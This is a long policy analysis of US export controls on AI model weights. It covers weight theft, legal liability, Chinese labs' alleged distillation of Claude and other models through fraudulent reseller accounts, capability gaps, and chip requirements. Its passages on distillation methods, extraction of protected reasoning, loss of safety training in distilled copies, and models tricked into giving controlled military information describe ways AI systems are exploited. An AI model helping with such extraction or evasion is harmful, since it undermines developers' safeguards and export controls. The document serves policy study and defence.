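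The lack of public reports of states stealing frontier weights is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one state theft in ten becomes public. If states had stolen frontier weights three times, the chance that none of the thefts had become public would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if there had been no thefts. The lack of reports is thus only about 1.4 times as likely if there were no thefts as if there were three.

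Critics can't treat the silence as evidence of theft either. A theft would probably stay secret, but that doesn't show that one took place. The distillation campaigns are slight evidence against theft, because a firm that had a model's weights could produce as many answers as it liked on its own computers. The six firms therefore probably did not have the weights of the models they were questioning. An intelligence service might still have them and not share them with its country's companies.

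### Who is liable for stolen weights

Sending controlled weights out of the United States without a licence is an illegal export even if the sender stole them. While the 2025 control was in the regulations, a spy who copied a covered model to a server abroad, or an employee who posted a drive containing one to Shanghai, would have violated it as well as any laws against theft and hacking. Anyone who then sent the file on to another country would have made an unlicensed re-export.

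It is less clear whether a careless victim would be liable. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, reserves criminal penalties for wilful violations, but BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent. The Act also forbids causing or permitting a violation by someone else. BIS could argue that a developer with very poor security had permitted the theft. A court might well reject this, since permitting something normally means knowing about it. None of the cases above tested the argument, and the reports of the Ding case mention no penalty for Google.

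BIS would have had a simpler case against a company that sent weights abroad under the 2025 exception and ignored its storage conditions. The exception would not have applied, so the transfer would have been an unlicensed export, whether or not anyone later stole the weights.

Unlike the laws against theft, export law also covers willing sellers. A developer that sold its own weights to a Chinese military contractor would not be stealing a trade secret or breaking into a computer, and only something like an export control would prohibit the sale.

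For some thefts, an export charge might also be easier to prove than economic espionage. The espionage charges against Ding failed over whether he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. An export violation depends on what someone sent and where it went. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would still have to show that the defendant acted wilfully, but not that they intended to benefit a foreign government.

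Even if the files had been controlled, Ding's conduct would not have fitted such a charge neatly. Prosecutors would have needed to prove that he sent them abroad or released them to a foreign national, but the thefts described at his trial were uploads to a Google account and a download to his own computer. The deemed-export rule would not have given Google a reason to restrict his access either, because he became a lawful permanent resident of the United States in 2021 and the EAR do not treat permanent residents as foreign for this purpose.

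The US government can also punish companies that benefit from a theft. The Commerce Department can put them on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods and technology. *US Imposes New Sanctions on China Actors*, a State Department statement republished by STL.News, gives trade secret theft as one of the reasons the Commerce Department added a group of nineteen Chinese entities to the list. Those listings did not require a control on weights.

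The government can also use sanctions, which don't depend on export law. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 requires them against foreigners who knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* dates the first use of the Act to February 2026. The target was a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools from a former manager at an American defence contractor. The tools were supposed to be sold only to the United States and certain allies. The State Department's accusation against Zhisuan follows the Act's wording closely. So even after BIS removed ECCN 4E091, the government could still punish a company that profited from stolen weights, if it could identify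 the company.

### What a licence can do about theft

A licence requirement can make theft harder, even though thieves don't apply for licences, partly by limiting the number of copies. Nevo and colleagues list additional, less secure copies as one route by which attackers could get a model. Suppose that each site with a copy has a 2 per cent chance of losing it to a thief in a given year, independently of the other sites. The chance of at least one theft that year is then 2 per cent with one site and 18 per cent with ten. The true figures are unknown, but every extra site gives thieves another chance, and refusing some exports keeps the number of sites down.

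The risk of theft also depends on where the copies are kept. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state has to steal the weights secretly. But a government willing to use state power against companies on its own soil has other options, including sending officials into the data centre, and RAND warns that organisations in such countries will find it significantly harder to secure their weights. Licensing officers can refuse to license exports of weights to those countries.

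A licence that also requires good security can affect which attackers succeed. If a host had to improve from SL2 to SL4 before receiving a model, criminals, disgruntled employees and ordinary intelligence operations would probably fail, and a state that wanted the weights would have to use one of its few OC5 operations. It might well do that for the best model in the world, but it is less likely to do it for every covered model or every new release. A rival that steals one model in three, several months late, is worse off than one that gets every model on the day training ends.

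Developers have good commercial reasons to protect their weights even without a legal duty to do so. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo accepts this but argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem. They might fall short because a developer deciding how much to spend on security will count its own losses from a theft, but has less reason to count the damage to a hospital or power company that someone later attacks with the stolen model.

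The risk of theft supports compulsory security, but not necessarily through export controls. The most obvious copy to steal is the developer's own, and an American developer usually keeps that copy in the United States. Export controls have no effect on it until the weights leave the country or reach a foreign national. A developer could have kept a covered model on badly protected servers in California, never exported it, and complied with ECCN 4E091 while a foreign intelligence service copied the file. To prevent that, the government would need a domestic security rule.

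## The argument that rivals can copy a model's abilities without its weights

A rival can copy much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights, by collecting the answers the developer sells and training its own model on them. Critics therefore argue that a weight control protects the wrong thing, because the abilities that BIS wanted to keep from adversaries can still go abroad even if the weights never leave the United States.

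### How distillation works

A company that wants to distil a model first chooses an ability, such as fixing errors in software, and writes many tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to the stronger model (the teacher) and throws out the poor answers. For programming tasks, it can automate this step by running each answer and keeping only the programs that work. Finally, the company trains its own model (the student) to give similar answers to the same tasks.

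Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, an existing Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse one expensive query many times.

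The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the better attempts. A distiller can use the teacher to score those attempts, so the student learns from the teacher's scores without copying its wording.

An API customer usually has less information to train on than the developer does. In the version of distillation Google researchers introduced in 2015, the student model learned from the probability that the teacher model gave to each possible answer. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, notes that outsiders using an API must learn from the answers alone.

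Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer a faster and cheaper product, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of service.

### Whether distillation is "model theft"

Outsiders can sometimes work out a model's weights from its answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces this research to a 2016 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, who extracted simple models with a moderate number of queries. For example, a formula that multiplies each of ten inputs by a weight and adds a constant has eleven unknown numbers, which can all be calculated from the answers to eleven well-chosen queries. Researchers have no comparable method for recovering all the weights of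 a large language model.

Distillation doesn't require a copy of the teacher model's weights. The student model gets its weights from its own training and can differ from the teacher in size and architecture. It learns only what the distiller asks about, whereas someone who steals the weights gets all the teacher's abilities and can modify the model at will. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale, although it can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of its own work.

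In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary on the Institute for Law & AI's website, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that "model theft" is also the wrong legal description. Distillation doesn't copy the developer's software code, and American copyright law doesn't treat an AI system as an author, so the developer would struggle to claim copyright in the model's answers. Patents are a poor fit too. Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and a developer gives ordinary answers to anyone with an account.

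Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained non-public material such as a model's full chain of reasoning, but sees no evidence that they have. This exception could become important. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models. Neither company's account establishes how much the distillers got.

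A distiller may be easier to prosecute for how it gains access than for the distillation itself. Since the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, merely breaking a website's terms of service has generally not been a computer crime. But Sokhansanj thinks a distiller that uses false accounts to regain access after the developer has blocked it could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

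The classification affects which penalties the government can use. Sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act punish trade secret theft, so if Sokhansanj is right, they would not apply to most distillation. The Entity List is more flexible, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration would consider using it against firms whose distillation amounted to theft.

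### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | Abilities allegedly targeted | Some of Anthropic's grounds for blaming the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and rewriting politically sensitive requests to suit Chinese censorship | Data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
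| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision | Data attached to the requests matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | The timing matched MiniMax's public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

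The totals are large, but each account averaged only about 670 exchanges. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a bigger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models*, 2026). If that campaign lasted two months, each account averaged about 19 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Limiting each account's use would therefore do little, so a developer has to recognise that thousands of accounts are working together.

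OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to a House committee, eleven days before Anthropic's first. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests, and it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers. The memo also suggests that OpenAI had tried to block the practice without ending it (Taipei Times, 2026). Google published a report on distillation the same day as the memo. Toner counts Google among three American companies that detected distillation attempts by Chinese firms.

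The White House took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in a memorandum to federal agencies that entities based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times). The concession is fairly credible because it weakened his own argument that the practice was a serious threat.

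Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that in July the administration accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that week that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's models.

Moonshot had little time to use Fable in training K3. Fable had been out for only a few days when a Commerce Department order on 12 June led Anthropic to suspend access, and The National Law Review dates Fable's return to 1 July and K3's release to 16 July. The MiniMax episode suggests that a laboratory can switch to a new teacher model within a day, so Moonshot could have used Fable for some late training, but Fable can hardly account for the months of work that must have come before. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models for much longer.

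Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's improvements came from original changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The three laboratories accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) presents the accusations as part of a new round of American technology controls.

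Outsiders can confirm some of this, because Chinese researchers, including Alibaba's, say in papers reviewed by Reuters that they have trained models on the output of American ones. The evidence for the size of the secret campaigns and who ran them comes mostly from the American companies' own records, which outsiders can't inspect. The companies have a commercial interest in the matter, although Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) supports sanctions against the laboratories but acknowledges that the public record doesn't show how much any of them relies on distillation.

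### How much the student learns

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a laboratory gains. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 words of useful text, the total would be 16 billion words. According to Toner, developers train leading models on several trillion words. The distilled text would add less than 1 per cent even to a collection of two trillion. It could still be worth far more than its share, because the distiller chose it to teach particular skills.

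The small quantity fits the view that distillation mostly affects post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation are likely to affect some Chinese laboratories sooner because they affect the post-training of intermediate releases. The large pretraining runs that give a new flagship model its basic abilities depend more on computing power.

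*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) reports controlled experiments with Qwen and Llama models that compared each student before and after it was trained on its teacher's answers. The researchers measured how close the two models' answers were in meaning and used classifiers to identify which model had written an answer. Distillation brought the answers closer in meaning and made the classifiers less accurate, but the classifiers could still tell the models apart. The researchers warn that similarity in meaning can overstate how much of the teacher's behaviour the student has acquired.

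That test measures imitation, which is related to ability but distinct from it. A student model might solve every problem its teacher can and still be distinguishable by its phrasing. Another might copy the teacher's confident explanations but get the answers wrong.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the teacher worked through each problem normally and a second step rewrote its reasoning to make it less useful for training. Two students, with four and eight billion parameters, performed worse after training on the rewritten reasoning. Simply telling the teacher to produce unhelpful reasoning from the start had little effect, as the students' accuracy stayed within 3 per cent of what they achieved with normal reasoning.

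The result suggests that a developer can reduce what rivals learn without refusing to answer them. It is weaker evidence of how much a leading Chinese laboratory gains from distillation, because such a laboratory starts with a far larger model and a large research staff. To measure that gain directly, someone would have to train two versions of a flagship model, identical except that only one used a rival's answers. A laboratory might compare them privately, but one accused of theft has little reason to publish its findings.

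A distilled copy may not keep the original model's safeguards. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the training that makes Claude refuse to help with weapons or cyber attacks. Sokhansanj treats this as an open question and proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) study both this and whether distillation transfers dangerous abilities at all.

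### Why the weight control did not apply

ECCN 4E091 covered a model's parameters, which a rival never receives when it distils the model by training on its outputs. BIS deliberately left API access open in its guidelines for data centres abroad.

Under the 2025 rule, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba would have faced a presumption of denial if it had asked for a covered model's weights, because of where its parent company is headquartered, but the rule did not stop it from buying the model's answers. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and says that export control law allowed it.

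Other parts of export law do cover some model outputs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that information needed to make a controlled item is also controlled, whether a person or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, an American policy organisation, tested models from four American developers, and every model produced information about military equipment that would probably require an export licence. The institute did not check the information by building anything from it. Under the article's interpretation, the company that runs the model is the exporter and could face civil penalties even if the user tricked the model into answering.

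A rule about the content of answers would still miss most of the distillation that Anthropic describes. A single answer containing the design of a missile guidance system could break export law, but solutions to a million ordinary programming exercises contain nothing that the law controls, even though a laboratory's student model may learn far more from them. To stop the laboratory from collecting them, the government would have to restrict harmless text based on who is buying it and why.

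### Controlling answers or checking customers

The government could require a licence for access to a model, as it briefly did for Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Most proposals are narrower. The Just Security article on outputs recommends focusing on the most sensitive technical fields and applying stricter standards to them than to ordinary dual-use information. It warns that broad restrictions would make American models less useful while Chinese developers faced no comparable limits.

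The Atlantic Council would focus on customers and learn from attempts to control spyware. In 2013, dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of arms and dual-use technology. Some countries never joined and others enforced the restrictions loosely, so vendors moved their business. When Israeli export controls restricted the spyware company QuaDream, it reached the European market through a subsidiary outside Israel. The Atlantic Council concludes that controls based on named countries and companies fall behind because owners can create new companies faster than governments can list them.

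It therefore recommends that AI resellers and business customers disclose who ultimately owns them. It also recommends that officials track key people as they move between companies, extend the screening of American investment abroad, and bring allies into the same system.

The comparison with spyware vendors works well for the resellers that Anthropic blames, which can close one company and open another. It works less well for the developers, because a spyware vendor moves to another country to make a sale, while Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep distillers out. The government would therefore be helping the developers enforce rules they already have. The developers' interests diverge from the government's when the customer is profitable and the risk of distillation is uncertain, as with a large company's subsidiary in Singapore.

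Checks would also burden ordinary customers. Suppose distillers hold 1,000 of a provider's million accounts, and a screening system catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 900 distillers' accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones. Toner warns that measures against distillation are likely to obstruct some normal business use, and prefers measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers.

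Congress has also considered punishing companies that copy models' abilities. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, would require the government to identify and publicly list them. Officials would then decide whether to put them on the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets. American developers could also defend themselves together more easily if they knew what information competition law lets them share. Just Security cites a report that uncertainty about this was limiting what they shared.

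By November 2026, developers' own defences against distillation seemed to be having an effect. In a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, a person familiar with Z.AI, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, said that better safeguards were part of the reason its GLM-5.5 model was late. Another source said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. Both sources are anonymous, and the delays coincided with new American limits on computing power abroad. But if Moonshot did switch to other companies' models, defences at only two companies will mostly shift distillation to their competitors.

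### What the capability gap shows

If distillation made secret weights worthless, Chinese models should match American models soon after the American ones are released. CAISI has tested this by running both countries' models on the same problems. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026).

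The gap looked smaller in July, when CAISI (2026) assessed Z.AI's GLM-5.2. It judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but still behind the American frontier. The National Law Review reports that CAISI found it comparable overall to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which it describes as about six months older. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so they came out closer to four months apart. Six months is closer to the time between Opus 4.6's release and CAISI's assessment.

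Kimi K3, released that same month, shows how much the gap depends on the test. It beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard, according to the National Law Review. But British and American government testers found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Cyber attacks were among BIS's reasons for controlling weights, so an average across many subjects may understate the gap that matters most for the control.

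The gap may have widened since. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad, and a person familiar with its plans thought its next flagship model might not appear until mid-2027. These are forecasts about release dates, and a late model could still be very good.

None of these figures isolates the effect of distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, also crediting advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner says several other factors are at least as important, including innovation by Chinese researchers.

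The campaigns that Anthropic describes also leave it unclear how much distillation contributes to a laboratory's progress. DeepSeek allegedly made 150,000 exchanges with Claude and MiniMax 13 million, yet, as Sokhansanj points out, DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. If distillation explained most of a laboratory's progress, one might expect the heaviest user to be ahead. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected on its own service, and OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of using its models too.

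The gap between closed and public models indicates how long keeping weights secret can delay rivals. If a public model catches up with a closed one after eight months, a thief who steals the closed model's weights on release day gains eight months over someone who waits for the public model. A thief who takes three months to steal them gains five. If the public model would have taken a year without distillation, then distillation would have shortened the useful life of the secret by a third, but the remaining eight months would still be worth protecting.

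Developers would keep their most valuable weights secret even without a legal control, so the control accounts for at most part of the eight months. It adds time only by preventing sales, careless transfers and thefts that would otherwise have happened. For a model on general sale, the capability gap is a rough upper limit on that added time.

The ceiling can be higher for a model that its developer keeps to itself or offers only to a few approved customers. CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek covers publicly released models, so it leaves out any time a developer uses a model privately before release. During that time outsiders have no answers to train on, so a rival that wants the model's abilities has to steal the weights, get help from someone with access, or develop the abilities independently.

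## The defenders' case that imperfect controls still work

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the bureau wanted its rule to reduce the risks from "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and the largest clusters of chips "at any given time". Because the aim is to reduce risk, the rule can succeed even if some copies escape.

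The preamble, as FR Tracker reproduces it, warns, for example, that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply instructions and troubleshooting advice that let non-experts make weapons cheaply. It also says that such models could bring large benefits "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions". BIS therefore expected models to go abroad, and wanted a say in who received them and how recipients guarded them.

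Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, published the best-known outside explanation of the rule one day after it took effect. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) wrote that the government was trying to keep the lead it shared with its partners, manage security risks and spread useful technology at the same time. He identified compute, the computing power that AI chips deliver, as the government's point of leverage.

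The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 67 public comments on the rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, sent one the day after the Commerce Department announced the rescission. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) supported the general approach, said weight security was becoming more important, and proposed changes to how the rule defined controlled models in relation to open-weight ones. Another supporter, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), asked BIS to secure important models stored abroad.

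These supporters and the design of the rule provide four arguments for the controls: few companies hold the weights, those companies have a lot to lose, a licence requirement governs ordinary business even if it does not stop spies, and a stolen file is of limited use without chips and engineers.

### A small number of companies to supervise

Training a model at the 10^26-operation threshold takes a lot of hardware. Suppose each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and the developer achieved 40 per cent of that. The training run would take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. A developer with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months.

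In *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*, a podcast recorded two days after the rule took effect, Frazier, Heim and colleagues (2025) discussed how few organisations the rule would affect. Heim said that no publicly existing model had yet passed the threshold, and that most of the world had never planned to build a cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs billions of dollars. He added that large American cloud companies owned most of the world's AI computing power. BIS could therefore have started with a short list of developers and hosts.

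The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, was more critical of the rule but saw the same logic in its treatment of chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls the rule's country tiers an admission that enforcement has practical limits. BIS could not police every data centre, so it tried to steer chips into "narrow, auditable corridors". The same approach suits weights, because a developer can serve customers in many countries from a few sites.

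A short list matters all the more because BIS has few resources. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, who was broadly sympathetic to the rule, told Frazier and colleagues that BIS was reportedly "chronically underfunded" and already struggling to keep up. If ten inspectors each reviewed four sites a year, they could cover a list of 40 sites annually, but a list of 400 would take them a decade.

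However, the number of companies understates the difficulty of enforcement, because each may employ hundreds of people who could leak a model, as an employee of a Mistral customer did. BIS would also have had little power over foreign developers that trained models without American chips, even if there were few of them.

### What a company would risk by cheating

BIS can threaten a company with offices, staff and customers in the United States much more effectively than it can threaten a spy. Under the Export Control Reform Act, it can fine violators up to a fixed sum or twice the value of the illegal transaction, whichever is larger, and bar them from exporting. Individuals who wilfully break the law can go to prison.

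The fine alone may not deter a company. Suppose a developer could sell its weights illegally for $100 million, at a $60 million profit, with a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. The largest fine based on the value of the sale would be $200 million, so the expected fine is only $20 million. But if BIS also barred the developer from exporting, and this cost it $5 billion in foreign business, the expected loss would rise to $520 million. Deterrence therefore works best on companies with a large lawful business abroad, and would do little to stop a shell company set up for a single sale.

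The rule also rewarded companies for complying. CSIS describes the authorisation for approved cloud companies as close to a universal pass to build data centres around the world. Heim reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was confident that his company could comply fully, and thought the rule was a very good deal for Microsoft. A company in that position would have risked losing its authorisation by cheating.

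It is unclear whether companies would have believed the threat. RAND studied how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and identified four requirements: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement mechanisms. BIS had written requirements and could impose penalties, but Egan worried about its capacity. She named "enforcement, enforcement, enforcement" as one of the two things she would be watching.

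### Who bears the cost

A rule that depends on law-abiding companies also puts most of its costs on them. A 2025 comment to BIS, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American leadership in AI was far from assured. It treats the worldwide spread of American models as a resource in itself, because developers can use data on how people around the world use the models in their research.

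That objection applies more to the rule's limits on chips than to its control on weights. The rule did not restrict API access, which lets developers see how customers use their models, whereas a customer that runs its own copy may send back no usage data. The weight control could still have reduced the data developers received if the licensing rules had kept them from opening data centres near foreign customers and the service had become worse as a result.

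The burden would also have been uneven. Heim said that the large cloud companies already met the security requirements for data centres, with perhaps a little more to do for model weights, but that smaller companies and new entrants would find the requirements harder to meet. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with $100 billion in revenue and 10 per cent for one with $200 million. If the costs drove smaller hosts out of the market, BIS would find supervision easier, but customers would have less choice.

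Foreign customers also bear some of the burden. CSIS warned that countries outside the favoured group might turn to open-weight models as an "escape hatch", which would help China because many of those models are Chinese. On whether China could replace American suppliers, Heim pointed out that only two of about 250 models with known hardware in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI had been trained on Huawei's chips. His figure dates from January 2025 and covers only training. An Indian bank that BIS refused a closed American model in late 2026 could download Kimi K3 instead, so refusing lawful buyers now costs American companies more and provides less protection.

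### Sales and hosting abroad

Developers of closed models seldom sell copies of their weights, so a ban on unlicensed sales would have blocked few planned deals. Overseas hosting matters more. CSIS considers it impractical to keep all AI infrastructure in the United States because demand for computing power is growing so fast, and says companies naturally build where electricity is cheap and governments offer incentives. Without a control, companies could put copies of their best models in any of those places.

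CSIS also describes the concern that a subsidiary could train a model above the threshold in a foreign data centre and then send the weights to China. The cloud company hosting the training is well placed to notice, since it rents out the chips. As a condition of its authorisation, it had to notify the authorities when someone trained such a model.

Lawful supply is also worth more to the recipient than a single theft. A customer under contract can expect each new version, along with help from the developer's engineers. A spy may spend months getting one version and have to start again when the next comes out. Blocking lawful supply is therefore worthwhile even when theft can't be fully prevented.

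Egan valued the security conditions because China was already putting so much money and covert effort into catching up. She did not expect the rule to substantially affect that effort, so she supported the conditions as a way to protect what American companies send abroad. Heim noted that, as far as he knew, no equivalent requirement protected weights inside the United States.

### The chips that a stolen copy needs

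Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run the model. To answer requests at a useful speed, a model normally has to fit in the memory of the AI chips running it. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, and a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at eight bits per parameter. The weights alone would therefore need at least 20 H200s, though compression lowers that number.

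| Storage | File size | Chips needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 5.6 terabytes | 40 |
| 8 bits per parameter | 2.8 terabytes | 20 |
| 4 bits per parameter | 1.4 terabytes | 10 |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 terabytes | 12 |

Many thieves could afford even 20 chips. At $40,000 each, they would cost $800,000, less than the $1 million that RAND allows for a single operation by a criminal group. A thief could also rent them. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI persuasion, noted that anyone could run an open model the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 on cloud chips for less than $20 an hour. K3 has sixteen times as many parameters, but a small company could still afford sixteen times that price, or less than $320 an hour.

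Serving many users is much harder, because each task also needs working memory for the text the model is processing. Suppose a task needs 10 gigabytes. A group of 24 chips has 3,384 gigabytes of memory. Loading the 8-bit weights leaves 584 gigabytes, enough for 58 tasks at once. Running 100,000 tasks at once would take about 41,000 chips. With 4-bit weights, each group could handle 198 tasks, and the total would fall to about 12,000 chips. Compressing the weights further could not bring the total below about 7,100, because the tasks' working memory alone would fill that many chips.

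Chip shortages therefore limit how widely a thief can use a model much more than whether it can use the model at all. An intelligence service searching for flaws in a rival's software might need only a few dozen chips, but a government that wants a model to read the messages of millions of people, or to serve its whole economy, needs thousands. This makes chip shortages a better protection against mass surveillance than against help with designing a weapon, two of the dangers that BIS listed.

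American chip controls seem to constrain Chinese developers. *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his company's problem had never been money, only the export control on advanced chips. However, IAPS's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence* reports that smugglers had brought substantial quantities of chips into China, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reportedly made enough chip parts for Huawei to build a million AI processors. So the Chinese state can find enough chips to run a few copies of a stolen model.

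IAPS calls the theft of weights a potential "compute shortcut". By the estimate above, training a model at the threshold occupies 100,000 chips for a month, while running one copy takes about 20, so a thief avoids almost the entire hardware cost of getting the model. Theft is most valuable to someone who can't train an equivalent model, so the scarcity of chips is a much stronger reason to protect weights than to be relaxed about a theft that has already happened.

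The need for engineers is a smaller obstacle. Moonshot AI publishes K3 for anyone to run, so the methods for spreading such a large model across many chips are public, although a stolen model with an unusual design might need new software. Missing out on updates would hurt a commercial user more than someone who wanted the model's help with a weapon. A company selling access to a stolen model would gradually lose customers as the developer released better models, but someone building a weapon could go on using the old version.

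### When a single leak is enough

For some abilities, one leak might cause most of the harm. If a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, publishing its weights would make that guidance available to anyone who can rent a few servers.

The harm from a leak depends largely on who gets the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that even bitter rival states have little to gain if rogue actors seize weights and cause disasters that threats of retaliation cannot deter. A state that steals a dangerous model would therefore have good reason to keep it from everyone else. The paper concludes that great powers can use export controls, information security and the security of AI systems to prevent catastrophic rogue actors from emerging.

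That conclusion is too confident. It assumes the thief will guard the model well, but a military laboratory that copied it from a careless developer could be careless too. Still, the argument is right that an imperfect control can be useful. Keeping a dangerous model off public websites could prevent amateurs from using it even if two or three governments had secret copies.

### RAND's model of falling costs

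In a RAND report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) analyses how long governments can keep a dangerous ability away from actors they don't trust. In his model, an actor has an incentive to acquire the ability when its value to that actor exceeds the cost of acquiring it. After a leading developer has demonstrated the ability, this cost tends to fall because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. As it falls, more actors have an incentive to acquire the ability.

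The government tolerates access by some of the actors willing to pay for it. Enforcement officials must deal with the rest, and the control becomes unsustainable when this is more work than the government can handle. The table uses invented numbers: the cost of access halves every year, each halving doubles the number of actors willing to pay, the government tolerates ten of them, and monitoring each of the others costs $2 million a year.

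| Year | Cost of acquiring the ability | Actors willing to pay | Actors to keep out | Cost of monitoring them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $500 million | 20 | 10 | $20 million |
| 2 | $250 million | 40 | 30 | $60 million |
| 3 | $125 million | 80 | 70 | $140 million |
| 4 | $62.5 million | 160 | 150 | $300 million |

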